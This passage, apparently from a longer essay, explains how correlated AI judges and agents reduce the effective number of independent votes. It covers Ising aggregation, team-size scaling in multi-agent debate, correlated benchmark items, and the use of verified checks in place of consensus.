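The first sum runs over the judges and the second over pairs of judges. Jⱼ is judge j's vote, and hⱼ describes how inclined that judge is to vote 1. The coupling Wⱼₖ links judges j and k. If it is positive, they are more likely to vote 1 together than their separate inclinations imply.

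Bayes' rule then compares how probable the observed votes are under each label. If all couplings are zero, the judges are independent given the truth, and the best rule is a weighted vote. A weighted vote is still best if the couplings are the same for both labels, although the right weights and threshold change. If the couplings differ between labels, agreement between two particular judges is itself evidence, and the best rule must include it.

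When judges share errors, a majority verdict can be more likely wrong than right, even if every judge is better than chance. Suppose two judges are each right 60% of the time. They vote independently on good responses, so both vote "good" on 36% of these. On bad responses the same tricks fool both of them, so they always vote alike, and both vote "good" on 40%. Two "good" votes from this pair are therefore slightly more common when the response is bad. Now suppose a third judge, independent of the pair and also right 60% of the time, votes "bad". If the odds that the response is good were even before the votes, they are now (0.36/0.40) × (0.40/0.60), or 0.6 to 1, so the response is probably bad even though two of the three judges voted "good".

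Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that such failures can persist however many judges are added. In their most extreme example, each judge has a 50% chance of voting 1 whatever the true label, but the judges tend to vote together under one label and split evenly under the other. With enough judges, the size of the majority identifies the label almost perfectly. A method that assumes independence extracts no information from these votes and can do no better than always choosing the more common label.

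These proofs show what can happen, but not how often it happens with real judges. In a three-judge example from Balasubramanian and colleagues' preprint, assuming independence gives a label a 97% probability for one pattern of votes, when its true probability is 4%. But that pattern would occur on only about one item in 400. Across all patterns, ignoring dependence lowers accuracy from 86% to 84%.

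The gains on real data were larger. Ten models judged whether passages answered a question, whether online comments were toxic, and whether news summaries were accurate. The method learned the judges' inclinations and couplings from unlabeled items by alternating between estimating the labels and estimating the couplings.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising, same couplings for both labels | Ising, different couplings |
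|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of passages | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity of comments | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Accuracy of summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Modelling dependence gains 6 to 10 percentage points over the weighted vote, which is a better baseline than the majority vote for measuring what it adds. On summaries, about half of which were accurate, the majority vote did little better than chance. Weighting alone recovered most of the lost accuracy, probably because many judges leaned towards the same verdict. Models with more couplings also need more data. Ten judges form 45 pairs, so the richest model has 90 couplings to estimate. With 1,000 summaries, it did no better than the simpler Ising model.

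These results seem to conflict with *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which the established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Kohli argues that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from a panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. But the 2.2 figure applies to a plain average. A rule that uses the structure of the dependence can sometimes do better, as the best weighted average did with eight copies and two independent sources. Kohli did not test Ising models. Balasubramanian and colleagues do not list the best single judge among their main results, although the best single judge beat the majority on three of Kohli's four datasets.

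The couplings also give some information about where models come from. According to a conference poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues, average couplings were stronger between models from the same company than between models from different companies in eight of nine comparisons. For relevance, however, the differences were small (0.40 to 0.48 within companies and 0.38 between them).

An Ising model trained without labels still cannot separate quality from a bias that affects every judge equally. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest starting with a method that assumes independence, testing whether the judges remain correlated after accounting for the estimated labels, and switching to a richer model if they do. A small set of items with known answers can then show whether the added complexity helps.

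### How effective team size grows

The ceiling of 1/ρ assumes that the correlation stays the same as a group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna allow it to fall with the number of agents, N, by setting ρ = cN^(−β). The effective team size is then

N / [1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)]

If β is 0, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing with the team, but more and more slowly. If β is 1 or more, it eventually grows in proportion to the team. The formula is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that people pulling a rope each contribute less as the group grows.

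Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the formula to 44 combinations of model, task and working method, mostly with small open models and teams of up to 30 agents. The tasks were multiple-choice questions from many subjects, graduate-level science questions and mathematical word problems. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice. Before revising, it saw its teammates' answers in debates, only its own in self-correction, and answers to unrelated questions in the control.

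The main measure of effective size is based on entropy. It is 1 if all agents give the same answer and 4 if they divide evenly among four answers. On the mathematical problems, the effective size was only 1.8 for 30 debating agents, compared with 6.1 for 30 self-correcting agents. The fitted β was close to 0 for debate and about 0.25 for self-correction.

This measures the variety of answers, which is a poor guide to how much evidence they provide. Suppose 30 independent agents are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions. Most of them will give the same answer, so the measure would count them as about 1.5 agents. This could partly explain why the study found the lowest ceilings for the strongest models.

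Varied wrong answers have the opposite effect. The self-correcting team's effective size falls from 6.1 to 1.4 when it is calculated from how often its agents are right and wrong on the same problems. The debating team's effective size is 1.1 by the same calculation. The two teams were also about equally accurate, at 28% and 26%. The figures based on correctness are therefore the relevant ones for judging how far to trust an agreement.

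Debate often produced misleading agreement. On the graduate-level science questions, all 30 agents ended up with the same answer 76% of the time. They were unanimous and wrong on 48% of all questions, so nearly two thirds of the unanimous answers were wrong.

The formula is useful in practice because researchers can use it to predict the results for a large team from a small pilot. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted it to teams of two, three and five agents, then predicted the effective size, as measured by entropy, for teams of seven to thirty. For teams built on one model, the average error was 5% to 12%, compared with 7% to 14% for a constant correlation. The error was 27% for teams that mixed three models, the kind of team that someone seeking independent answers would want.

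To predict how often a majority is right, Bertalanič and Fortuna treat the number of correct votes as normally distributed. If each agent is right with probability p and the effective number is m, the majority is right with probability of about

Φ[(p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/m)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For eleven independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, this gives 93%, close to the exact 92%. For a very large group with the same accuracy and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 79%. The true figure is 77% if the correlation comes from questions of varying difficulty, but 91% if the voters sometimes all repeat one answer.

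Predictions of majority accuracy from small teams were off by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on average for single-model debates, and by up to 7.2 points for mixed teams. The single-model test was fairly easy because, with only one or two effective votes, the formula predicts roughly the accuracy of a single agent. The formula also assumes two options. On questions with many possible answers, the right answer can win with far fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered.

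### Counting benchmark items and benchmarks

Evaluations of AI models raise the same problem, because a benchmark's questions may not be independent. If ten questions concern the same reading passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions in groups of ten, and the correlation between scores within each group is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the benchmark estimates accuracy about as precisely as 357 independent questions would.

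For a model that scores 80%, the 95% margin of error is then 4.1 percentage points instead of 2.5. Writing ten more questions for each of the 100 passages would raise the effective number only to 417, while adding 100 new passages with ten questions each would raise it to 714. To compare two models on the same questions, an evaluator should calculate the difference between their scores on each question and measure how correlated these differences are within passages. Both models may score low on the same passages, in which case much of the dependence cancels out.

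Scores on different benchmarks can also be correlated. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and identified three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that three components explained about 97% of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and that the largest explained nearly 80%. The participation ratio for these shares is about 1.5.

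Both studies predate current models, and the result depends on which models an analyst includes. If some models are tiny and others huge, general ability will dominate the scores. Among models of similar strength, differences in specific skills should matter more.

The number of factors shows how many different things the benchmarks measure, and the error correlation shows how precisely they measure each one. Benchmarks can have few factors without repeating each other's errors. Ten mathematics tests may all measure one ability, but if their errors are unrelated, together they measure it much more precisely than one test would. They would still provide little evidence about whether the model gives safe medical advice.

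Adding more items also cannot correct a biased judge. If one language model grades every answer and prefers long ones, a larger benchmark shrinks the margin of error around a biased score. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* warns that more data can make an evaluation "more confidently wrong" when the method of combining judgements rests on false assumptions. It proposes estimating each judge's reliability and the models' quality together.

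### When the answer can be checked

Counting sources is unnecessary when someone can check the answer. If twelve models propose factors of a large number, multiplying the factors shows whether they are correct, even if the models share training data.

A recent case from computer science shows that a check can outweigh a consensus. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, needs a running time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI (The New York Times, 2026, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*). Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

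The researchers who had relied on the hypothesis shared much of their evidence, namely that nobody had found a fast enough algorithm. But even if their opinions had been fully independent, a valid disproof would have shown them to be wrong. Anthropic also published a refutation that month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. A second result from another company's model would have been important evidence if no proof had been checked, but because one has been, it adds almost nothing to the case against the hypothesis.

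A computer check applies only to the statement written in the formal language. People still have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means, which requires careful reading rather than a large number of opinions. Software tests are a weaker check because they cover only some of a program's possible inputs.

Even when checking every answer is impractical, checking a sample can replace part of the calculation. For example, when Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts measures this rate directly, without estimating correlations or assuming a model of how they arise. With 100 checked verdicts, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points. The result applies only to similar items.

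### The case against a single number

An effective number can seem more precise than it is. The interval of 2.07 to 2.31 for Kohli's panel accounts only for uncertainty from sampling items in one dataset. The estimates for AlphaNLI and for step-by-step reasoning fall outside it. Kohli notes that a different choice of judges might also change the result.

Even within one dataset, the effective number of independent votes depends on what the user wants to know. The panel was worth 1.85 votes on pairs of sentences that contradicted each other and 2.40 on pairs where the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second. Someone who uses the panel to find contradictions would overestimate its independence by relying on the overall figure of 2.18.

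Kohli recommends caution when the effective number is less than half the number of judges, but a developer could meet this fixed threshold by removing judges, without making the rest any more independent. With a correlation of 0.39, three judges would pass because they are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, or 56% of their number. Nine judges would fail at 24%, even though they provide more information.

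These objections count against reporting the number alone, but leaving it out would encourage readers to treat twelve reports as twelve independent sources. The city's staff could instead state that the twelve reports came from three models and one traffic survey, and that their plain average is worth between 1.6 and 2.0 independent reports, judging by past bus lanes. For readers who suspect that the models share more errors on this lane than on past ones, the staff could add that the evidence for any time saving is no longer statistically significant if the correlation between models is above 0.47.
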